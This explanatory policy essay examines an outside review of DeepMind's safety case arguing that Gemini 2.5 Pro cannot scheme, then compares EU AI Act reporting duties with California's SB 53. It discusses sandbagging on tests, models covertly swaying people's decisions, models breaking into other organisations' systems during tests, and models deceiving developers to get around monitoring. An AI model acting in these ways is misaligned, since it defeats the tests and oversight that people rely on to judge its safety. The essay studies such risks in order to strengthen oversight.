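Barrett and colleagues also objected to DeepMind's claim that a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm by scheming, so showing that it lacks one is enough. They argued that a model with only one of the abilities might still cause severe harm, particularly if its environment supplied the other. They recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both, which is considerably harder.

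Two reviewers then went through the argument claim by claim, each taking one half and then criticising the other's work. They listed 20 defeaters and marked ten as problems DeepMind had already pointed out. DeepMind deserves credit for publishing these ten, which a company that wanted only to reassure people would probably have left out. But it didn't estimate the risk from them or explain why that risk was acceptable. It said only that it expected the case to hold in the near future.

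One of the most important premises was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The diagram labelled the supporting evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph saying that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company.

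The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which faulty software caused large losses without anyone having to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

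The CrowdStrike example clearly refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is less convincing, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion minimum for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, so they provide little direct evidence of how well oversight catches deliberate sabotage. But they show that one approved change can do enormous damage, so the premise is unsafe to rely on without further evidence.

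### Weighing the tests

The reviewers next rated how strongly the test results supported each of DeepMind's claims, on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. To do this, they considered whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly at these particular tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the corresponding abilities in real use.

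Part of the reason was that the tests overlapped. DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine were variations on one task, in which the model had to notice that it could not finish its work without changing a settings file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. A model might also have failed some tasks because it was poor at planning or using tools.

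Barrett and colleagues chose not to report numerical probabilities, because the inputs would be subjective and the pieces of evidence were not independent. An invented example shows how much independence matters. Suppose that a top claim needs five sub-claims to be true, and that the developer is 95 per cent confident in each. If they are independent, the confidence in all five together is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

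So an argument made of five apparently solid claims has almost a one in four chance of containing a false one. If it does, the argument no longer shows that the system is safe, though the system may still be safe.

Now suppose that all five sub-claims rely on a single assumption, such as that the model did its best in the tests. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". Say there is a 4 per cent chance that the model was sandbagging, and that all five sub-claims fail if it was. For each sub-claim to remain at 95 per cent overall, it must hold about 99 per cent of the time when the assumption is true (0.95 ÷ 0.96). Confidence in all five is then:

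0.96 × (0.95 ÷ 0.96)⁵ ≈ 0.91

Overall confidence goes up because the failures tend to happen together. Five sub-claims, each held with 95 per cent confidence, can support an overall confidence of anywhere from 75 to 95 per cent, depending on how their failures are related.

Dependence has the opposite effect when one claim is supposed to back up another, as in DeepMind's either/or step. If two independent claims each have a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, both are wrong only 0.25 per cent of the time. If they share a 4 per cent chance of being wrong because of sandbagging, both are wrong about 4 per cent of the time, or 16 times as often. In DeepMind's case, sandbagging could have affected the tests of both abilities. If the reviewers are right that DeepMind must show both abilities to be missing, neither claim backs up the other, and two independent claims, each with 95 per cent confidence,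 support the conclusion with only about 90 per cent confidence.

These figures help show the structure of an argument, but a developer should be wary of publishing one as its measure of safety, because nobody has good grounds for choosing 95 rather than 85 per cent for a claim about what a model cannot do. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise improved their thinking, but they did not find its outputs directly useful.

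### Arguing the opposite

Finally, the reviewers wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, an approach Leveson recommends as a remedy for confirmation bias.

In their first counter-case, the reviewers challenged DeepMind's reliance on tests. DeepMind had acknowledged that sandbagging was possible but had not ruled it out. The reviewers also argued that the makers of systems capable of severe harm usually have to demonstrate a failure probability of around one in a billion, which no known method can do by testing alone. Under standard statistical assumptions, a tester would need about three billion independent trials without a failure to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*,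 likewise hold that testing alone is insufficient for assurance. That conclusion applies to every safety case built only on capability tests, however carefully the developer designs the tests.

Another counter-case concerned human oversight. DeepMind had not said who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or who could shut the model down. AI systems work faster than people and can produce more than people can read, and reviewers used to good results tend to stop checking. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35 and 56 per cent of the time. By relying on oversight, DeepMind had also added a control argument to what it presented as an inability argument, and a control argument needs evidence that the safeguards work.

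The remaining counter-case was that DeepMind's evidence covered the model but not the organisation that would run it. Developers update models continually, so a test of one version proves little about the next unless the company controls and retests its changes. The safety case also did not identify who could stop a deployment if commercial pressure began to weaken oversight, although DeepMind had listed that pressure among its defeaters.

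The reviewers concluded that the safety case had important gaps given the stakes, and they attributed these gaps more to the state of the field than to failings specific to DeepMind. They did not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

### What the reviewers want from developers

Most of the recommendations would make it harder for a developer to leave its argument vague. With each safety case, it should state:

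- which decision the case supports, and which version of the system it covers;
- who will use the system, with what tools and under what oversight;
- how it designed each test, where it set the pass mark and why;
- which parts of the argument are weakest, and what evidence would overturn the conclusion;
- which unresolved risks it has accepted, and on what grounds;
- when the case expires, and which changes would end it sooner.

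An outsider could check whether a developer had supplied each of these without having access to the model. Judging whether the answers are true requires more information, so Barrett and colleagues want trusted reviewers to be able to run tests themselves, read logs of the model's work and see how the monitoring works in practice. If a developer has to withhold material, it should say that the material exists, explain its part in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

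They also recommend listing the company, rather than individual employees, as the author of a safety case that supports a deployment. This would make criticism less personal, and the company would take responsibility for the decision. The recommendation is close to Pavlock and McCandless's demand that an organisation's "directing minds" answer for it.

Working from public documents, six part-time reviewers found that central claims in the safety case lacked support. Without inside access, they could not have told whether DeepMind had misreported a test result or left out a bad one. A single round of comments took three months. The reviewers say that with faster replies from DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material, but they leave open whether a review could keep pace with commercial releases.

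### Do AI safety cases come too late?

Researchers at the University of York, a centre of safety case research, make a more basic criticism. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI developers and researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of what made safety cases valuable. The criticism carries extra weight because Habli has defended safety cases against their critics elsewhere.

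The review's main criticism is that most AI safety cases begin after the model exists. The developer tests it, finds no serious problem and argues that it is safe to deploy. In aerospace, engineers build the safety case from the start of development and use it to shape the design. Tests play a part, but engineering decisions make the aircraft safe. For AI, this would mean asking before training whether a new design would make a model's reasoning harder to follow, or changing the training to limit what the model can do with dangerous materials.

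Feakins and colleagues add that a document written at the end can easily become "paper safety", or mere paperwork compliance. They also point out that the argument for using safety cases in AI rests largely on their use in other industries. If AI developers don't adopt those industries' methods, that record is no reason to trust the results.

Defenders have a good answer in theory. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues described the safety case as a living document. They wanted developers to sketch the argument during development, use it to choose safeguards such as filtering the training data, and keep the evidence as they went. After release, developers would check whether each safeguard worked as well as claimed. The UK institute's researchers similarly described engineers consulting an evolving safety case when deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests for help stealing from a bank.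 Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss these steps, but consider the discussion too brief.

A defender could also point out that aircraft engineers understand why a wing holds, while AI developers do not understand in detail how training produces a model's abilities and have to learn a great deal by testing the result. This explains why developers rely so heavily on tests, but it does not make the tests better evidence. Developers also control a good deal before and during training, including the data they use and the behaviour they reward. Feakins and colleagues accept that the testing work is rigorous and could form an important part of a wider safety evaluation.

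The criticism is therefore stronger against current practice than against the original proposals. DeepMind's published case supports the criticism, since its argument starts with a trained model and relies almost entirely on tests of how that model behaves. To check whether a developer does better, a regulator could ask for dated drafts of the safety case from before and during training, and a record of any design decision that changed because of them.

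## The European Union's model report to the regulator

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had to work without the company's internal records. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office can now demand such records. Most leading Western developers have also signed a code of practice under which they give the office a full safety report on each of their most capable models, though they have to publish much less.

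### The AI Act and the code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

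Article 55 is short, and the detail is in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts prepared and the Commission published in July 2025. It sets out ten commitments on safety and security. The Commission has confirmed that companies may use the code to show compliance with the Act, but according to the code, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Companies that do not sign it must show compliance in some other way.

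The Act does not require third-party evaluation, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, but the code usually does. A developer that does not sign the code therefore has more room to argue that its own tests are enough.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026, and the major Chinese developers had not signed.

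The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

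### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

A signatory starts by writing a safety framework. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale manipulation. For each risk, it must define "measurable" tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when the model will reach the next tier.

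METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, shows what a measurable tier could look like. One tier begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Outsiders could at least dispute that threshold or try to test a model against it, though METR does not claim that its draft would make a model safe.

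The most important duty is in Measure 4.2, under which signatories will "only proceed" with developing, marketing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict, withhold or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. The duty covers use inside the company as well as release.

The company makes the determination itself, using criteria it wrote. It must include a safety margin to allow for weak tests, safeguards that fail and later improvements in the model, but the code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". A company that released a model without making any determination would clearly break its commitment, but a breach would be much harder to prove if the company made one on weak evidence. Unlike Britain's offshore regulator, the AI Office does not have to approve the decision first.

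Signatories must keep the framework up to date and record in a changelog how and why they changed it. This would address the unannounced revisions that Zhu found, provided that somebody compares the changelog with the texts. At least once a year, they must also assess their framework and record every time they did not follow it and why. The duty to send the framework to the AI Office does not cover this assessment, although it would probably be one of the most revealing documents a company produces.

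### The contents of the model report

A signatory must write a model report before putting a model on the EU market. Under Measure 7.2, the report must contain "a detailed justification" for accepting the risks, the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and a description of how the company made its decision. The company must say whether outsiders influenced the decision, but it does not have to name the person who approved the release.

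The conditions are especially useful because they show when a decision no longer holds. Suppose a developer accepts a model's cyber risk because its filters block harmful requests and only vetted customers can use its strongest abilities. The conditions would then include someone finding a reliable way around the filters, or the developer deciding to open those abilities to everyone. If either happened, the developer would have to update its report. Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind to specify such events in its safety case.

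The report must also give all the test results that bear on the systemic risks, explain how the company ran and scored each test, and compare the risks with and without safeguards. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random samples are much better evidence than examples the company has chosen, because an expert may notice from them that a model misunderstood the task or stopped early because of a software fault.

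The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A company that the office considers to be acting in good faith can instead send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later, so customers could be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the test results.

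### Outside evaluators

Signatories must also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model. These evaluators must not depend on the company financially or operationally, and the company must not control their conclusions. They should get adequate access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and enough time to test it. Samwald and colleagues say 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

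A company can skip outside evaluation in two cases. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that qualifies as a reference. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and it must not create any materially different route to harm. A new flagship model would normally fail this test because it is more capable than its predecessors.

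The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. This is the weaker exception because evaluators are scarce and the company decides who is qualified. The company must justify using either exception in the model report, where the AI Office can question the justification.

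After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again unless it is similarly safe or safer. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. This access is the best opportunity in the code for outsiders to contradict a developer, although only evaluators the developer selects receive it.

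### Updates and serious incidents

A company must update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined", for example by a near miss or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If the company deliberately makes a change that undermines the justification in this way, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model is similarly safe or safer.

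The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, so poor monitoring may delay the deadline. The company then reports every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report analysing the causes within 60 days after that.

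### What the public gets

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

| Document | What the AI Office receives, and when | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The unredacted text, within five business days of the company confirming it | A summary, if necessary, with no deadline |
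| Model report | The full report by market release, or up to 15 business days later after an interim report | A summary with "high-level descriptions" of the risk results and safeguards, if necessary, with no deadline |
| Updated model report | The new report and a changelog, within five business days of the company confirming it | A summary of the update, on the same condition |
| Serious-incident report | A first report within two to 15 days, then further reports | Nothing |

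Companies with only similarly safe or safer models do not have to publish even a summary of their framework. For any other model, outsiders can expect to learn in general terms which risks the company found and which safeguards it applied. The summary does not have to include the justification for accepting the risks, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, the sample outputs or the outside evaluators' reports. It can therefore omit most of what Bovens would call an account, although the AI Office receives the full account.

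The code gives company websites as an example of where to publish the summary but does not otherwise prescribe its form. A system card might qualify, but readers cannot tell which document a company is relying on unless the company identifies it. The Commission's page on the code lists the signatories but no published summaries. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is one public framework document.

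Members of the public also have no formal way to challenge a model report. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, and people with inside knowledge can report anonymously. A researcher in neither group could still write to the office but would have no right to an answer.

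### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

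On 11 September, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should get their models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

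Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that in October the Commission asked both companies about the incidents. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the Commission asked how many had occurred, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. The article dates the companies' replies to 24 November. In early December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. It had not announced a finding or a fine against either company.

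The case could clarify how far the rules apply before a model is released. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Act has exemptions for research and that lawyers dispute whether it covers the incidents. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The code requires a company to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, including during development and internal use. But the company has to write a model report only once it plans to put the model on the market, so it could use a powerful model internally for months without having to write one.

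### Confidential or public reporting

A confidential report to a regulator is in one respect a much stronger check than a system card, because the AI Office can see details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish, demand the documents behind them and test the model. According to Mondaq, companies risk fines if they give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to the AI Office's requests.

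Much depends on whether the regulator has the skill and access to use these powers. By May 2026, before its enforcement powers began, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but had not gained access to it. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested the model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* concluded that European regulators depended on companies volunteering access. The Commission has since gained the power to demand it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on companies' claims, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office. These are good signs, but they do not yet show that the office can find a serious error in a model report.

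Outsiders would struggle to tell if the AI Office could not examine the reports it receives, just as they could not see that QinetiQ had left the Nimrod reports unread. The code binds companies, so it does not oblige the AI Office to disclose when it received a report, whether anyone examined it or what they concluded. Political pressure makes this lack of disclosure more worrying. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and if the Commission dropped a case to avoid a trade dispute, the public might not be able to tell whether it had done so because of the evidence.

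The AI Advisory Forum offers a little scrutiny of the regulator. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the forum has one co-chair for commercial views and another for non-commercial views, and the AI Office briefed it on enforcement in November. A briefing does not let members check a model report for themselves.

The public could safely get much more information than it does now, although the most sensitive evidence cannot be published in full. A company can usually reveal which risk tier a model has reached, why it accepted the risk, who approved the release and what would make it reconsider, without helping anyone to build a weapon or evade a safeguard. The AI Office could then compare the public version with the confidential report and require a correction if the company had left out an important weakness.

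## California's SB 53 and the public transparency report

Under the EU's code, developers send a full safety report to the regulator and publish a summary at most. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, instead requires developers to publish a report on each new model by the day of release. The state government receives only a few further documents.

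### How the bill lost its audits

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. According to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), critics had attacked SB 1047 for creating new liability for harm caused by AI, requiring developers to build shutdown capabilities into their models, and making cloud computing companies check who their customers were. Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, how the state should govern AI instead.

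The working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill. It found that developers had not settled on norms for transparency and disclosed little in several key areas. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish information according to "clear standards developed by policymakers" and others could check their safety claims independently. It also recommended that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harm after release.

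Most of these ideas became law, but the independent checks did not. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, and said this would implement the working group's advice. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators added a third-party duty in July 2025 and removed it from the final text, according to CSIS. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener later predicted that audits could return under the next governor.

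### Who has to comply

The Act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the safety-related duties apply only to large developers.

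Outsiders can often find out a company's revenue, but they rarely know how much computing power it used. A developer near the computing threshold could treat itself as exempt without anyone noticing. Legislators anticipated this and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from January 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

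The Act deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
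- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Large-scale manipulation, one of the four risks that signatories of the EU code must always consider, is not on this list.

The Act also defines deployment narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Internal use alone therefore does not require a transparency report, just as it does not require a model report under the EU code.

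### The published framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security against model theft and handling of risks from internal use. Anyone could notice if a company published no framework or left out a subject.

The framework's contents are much harder to fault, because the company only has to describe its approach. The Act does not set a threshold or require any particular safeguard. A company must explain how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it need not promise to withhold a dangerous one. Signatories of the EU code, by contrast, promise to proceed only if they have found the risks acceptable.

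The duty to comply with the framework is the most important part of the Act, because it turns a company's own promises into legal obligations. The strength of those obligations depends on what the company promised. Suppose that one developer promises not to release any model that can complete more than 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, while another promises safeguards "proportionate to the risk". Both then release a model that completes 12 per cent. The first has broken the law, and anyone can see this if it publishes the score, but a breach by the second would be hard to prove. The Act therefore gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, although customers and the press may push for more specific ones. The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53, over OpenAI's GPT‑5.3‑Codex, concerned compliance with the company's own framework.

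Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The justification need not list every change, so it may not prevent the unannounced revisions that Zhu found when comparing successive frameworks, though readers who keep the old versions can find such changes. The 30-day period also apparently allows a company to loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version and publish the change afterwards.

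### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" model. Every frontier developer must include seven basic items, such as the release date and the intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card that contains all this satisfies the duty.

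The table goes through these items for an imaginary system card from a large developer.

| Required item | Entry in the imaginary card | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Website, means of contact and release date | A web address, a contact form and 3 March | All of it, in a few minutes |
| Languages and types of output | 40 languages; text and images | All of it, by using the model |
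| Intended uses and restrictions | General office work; no weapons research | Whether the entry agrees with the terms of use |
| Summary of risk assessments | "We tested for biological and cyber risks" | Whether the framework promised other assessments too |
| Summary of results | "The model is below our thresholds" | Very little, without the scores or the test conditions |
| Involvement of outside evaluators | "An outside group tested the model" | Very little, unless the group is named and free to talk |
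| Other steps under the framework | "Our safety committee reviewed the release" | Whether the framework required a review, but not whether it took place |

This card contains every required item, so an outsider would struggle to show that it breaks the Act. But readers learn almost nothing from it about the release decision. The card omits why the company considered the risk acceptable, who approved the release and what result would have stopped it, none of which the Act requires. The items that outsiders can check most easily have the least to do with safety. Companies may publish more, and the Act encourages them to follow industry best practice, but a company that cut its next system card down to the required items might still comply.

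The company also has some control over when it must publish a new report. Its framework must describe how it decides that a modification is substantial enough to require one. An outsider could hold the company to a precise rule, such as publishing a new report whenever a model's score on a named test rises by a fifth, but would have little basis for challenging a decision if the rule left it to the company's judgement.

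Even so, California requires a public summary by the day of release, which the EU code does not guarantee. A missing summary is therefore a clear breach.

### Redactions and false statements

A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers will therefore usually know that something is missing, though they cannot judge whether the company needed to remove it. But the risk sections of a transparency report are only summaries, so a company can leave out an unfavorable result without redacting anything, and it does not have to mention the omission.

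The ban on false statements could cover some of these omissions. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them, and a large developer may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The ban also covers statements outside the required documents, so it could apply to an executive's interview as well as a system card. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

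The exemption is sensible because the risks are uncertain and fear of punishment discourages candour. It also means that a case may depend on what the company knew at the time, which outsiders cannot see. The imaginary developer that removed a filter between its safety test and the launch would very likely have published a misleading figure, but outsiders could not tell from the system card alone. They have a better chance of spotting a misleading statement when two public sources contradict each other, for example if a company credits an evaluator with a biological risk test and the evaluator publicly says it tested only cyber risks.

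### Reports that only the state receives

Large developers must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Cal OES quotes this duty on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The summaries are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. They are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has sent one. The Act does not require Cal OES to review the summaries, so they could go unread.

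All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies to settle what "discover" means, since the Act leaves the word undefined and the deadline depends on it. A panel that Newsom appointed has since proposed cutting the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

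The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts when a catastrophic risk has materialised. An incident without such harm counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A foreign government could therefore steal a frontier model, or a model could break into another company's network, without creating a reportable incident. Signatories of the EU code must report a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone is hurt.

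Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. It must review developers' reports and "may" review the public's. From January 2027, it must publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. A researcher who knows of an incident will therefore find it hard to tell whether the company reported it.

### What employees can disclose

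Because much of the evidence stays inside the company, the Act relies heavily on employees. A developer may not punish a covered employee for disclosing information to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

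These protections are fairly strong for the people they cover. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous disclosures, give monthly updates to the person who made the disclosure, and share disclosures every quarter with officers and directors who aren't accused in them.

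The Act's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed a false statement would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Act also does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside researchers, so the information may reach the state without reaching the public. The Attorney General will publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about what employees disclosed.

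### Penalties

Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty covers missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that private citizens have no right to sue over these breaches.

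The penalty is small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, it is at most 0.2 per cent of revenue per violation, and the percentage is lower for a larger company. The EU's maximum fine is at least 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A developer could commit several violations, but the Act does not explain how to count them. The Act also gives the state no power to stop a release.

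Under SB 53, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue faces no civil penalty, even if it releases a model without the required transparency report and anyone can see the breach.

### Disclosure without verification

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". ARI, an advocacy group, expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text supports this objection, because it does not itself authorise any agency to inspect a developer's records or test its models. The AI Office has both powers in Europe. California's Attorney General could obtain internal documents during a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to bring one.

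Supporters of the Act reply that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. Singer and Phillips-Robins value the Act's flexibility because companies can fill in the requirements as they establish best practices. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the hope is that disclosure will inform later AI policy.

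This is a good argument against writing a particular test or pass mark into law, since either could be out of date within a year, but it is a weaker argument against verification. The audits that legislators removed would have checked each company against its own framework, so the state would not have had to decide what a good framework contains. A shortage of competent auditors was an obstacle in 2025, but the Assembly committee had already allowed for it by delaying the audit requirement until 2030. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that California has since passed laws on who may audit AI, but that these laws do not require developers to have an audit.

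The quality of the evidence is also in doubt. Policymakers can learn from many companies' reports only if the reports are accurate and reasonably comparable. The Legislature declared when it passed the Act that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but the Act lets each company choose its own tests, thresholds and level of detail.

### Choices for the state

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, is meant to guide officials through such problems. It describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim, which overstates the few powers the law contains. But the report doesn't treat SB 53 as sufficient for governing advanced AI. It also wants California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

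California faces several early choices, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The level of detail matters most to outsiders, because a duty to comply with a vague framework is almost impossible to enforce. The Act gives no agency explicit power to set a minimum level of detail. Officials could publish guidance, or the Attorney General could argue in court that an empty framework is not a "compliant document". Otherwise the Legislature would have to amend the law. The few incident reports that describe a serious failure will get prompt attention only if officials sort them well, which depends partly on having technical staff who can recognise such a failure.

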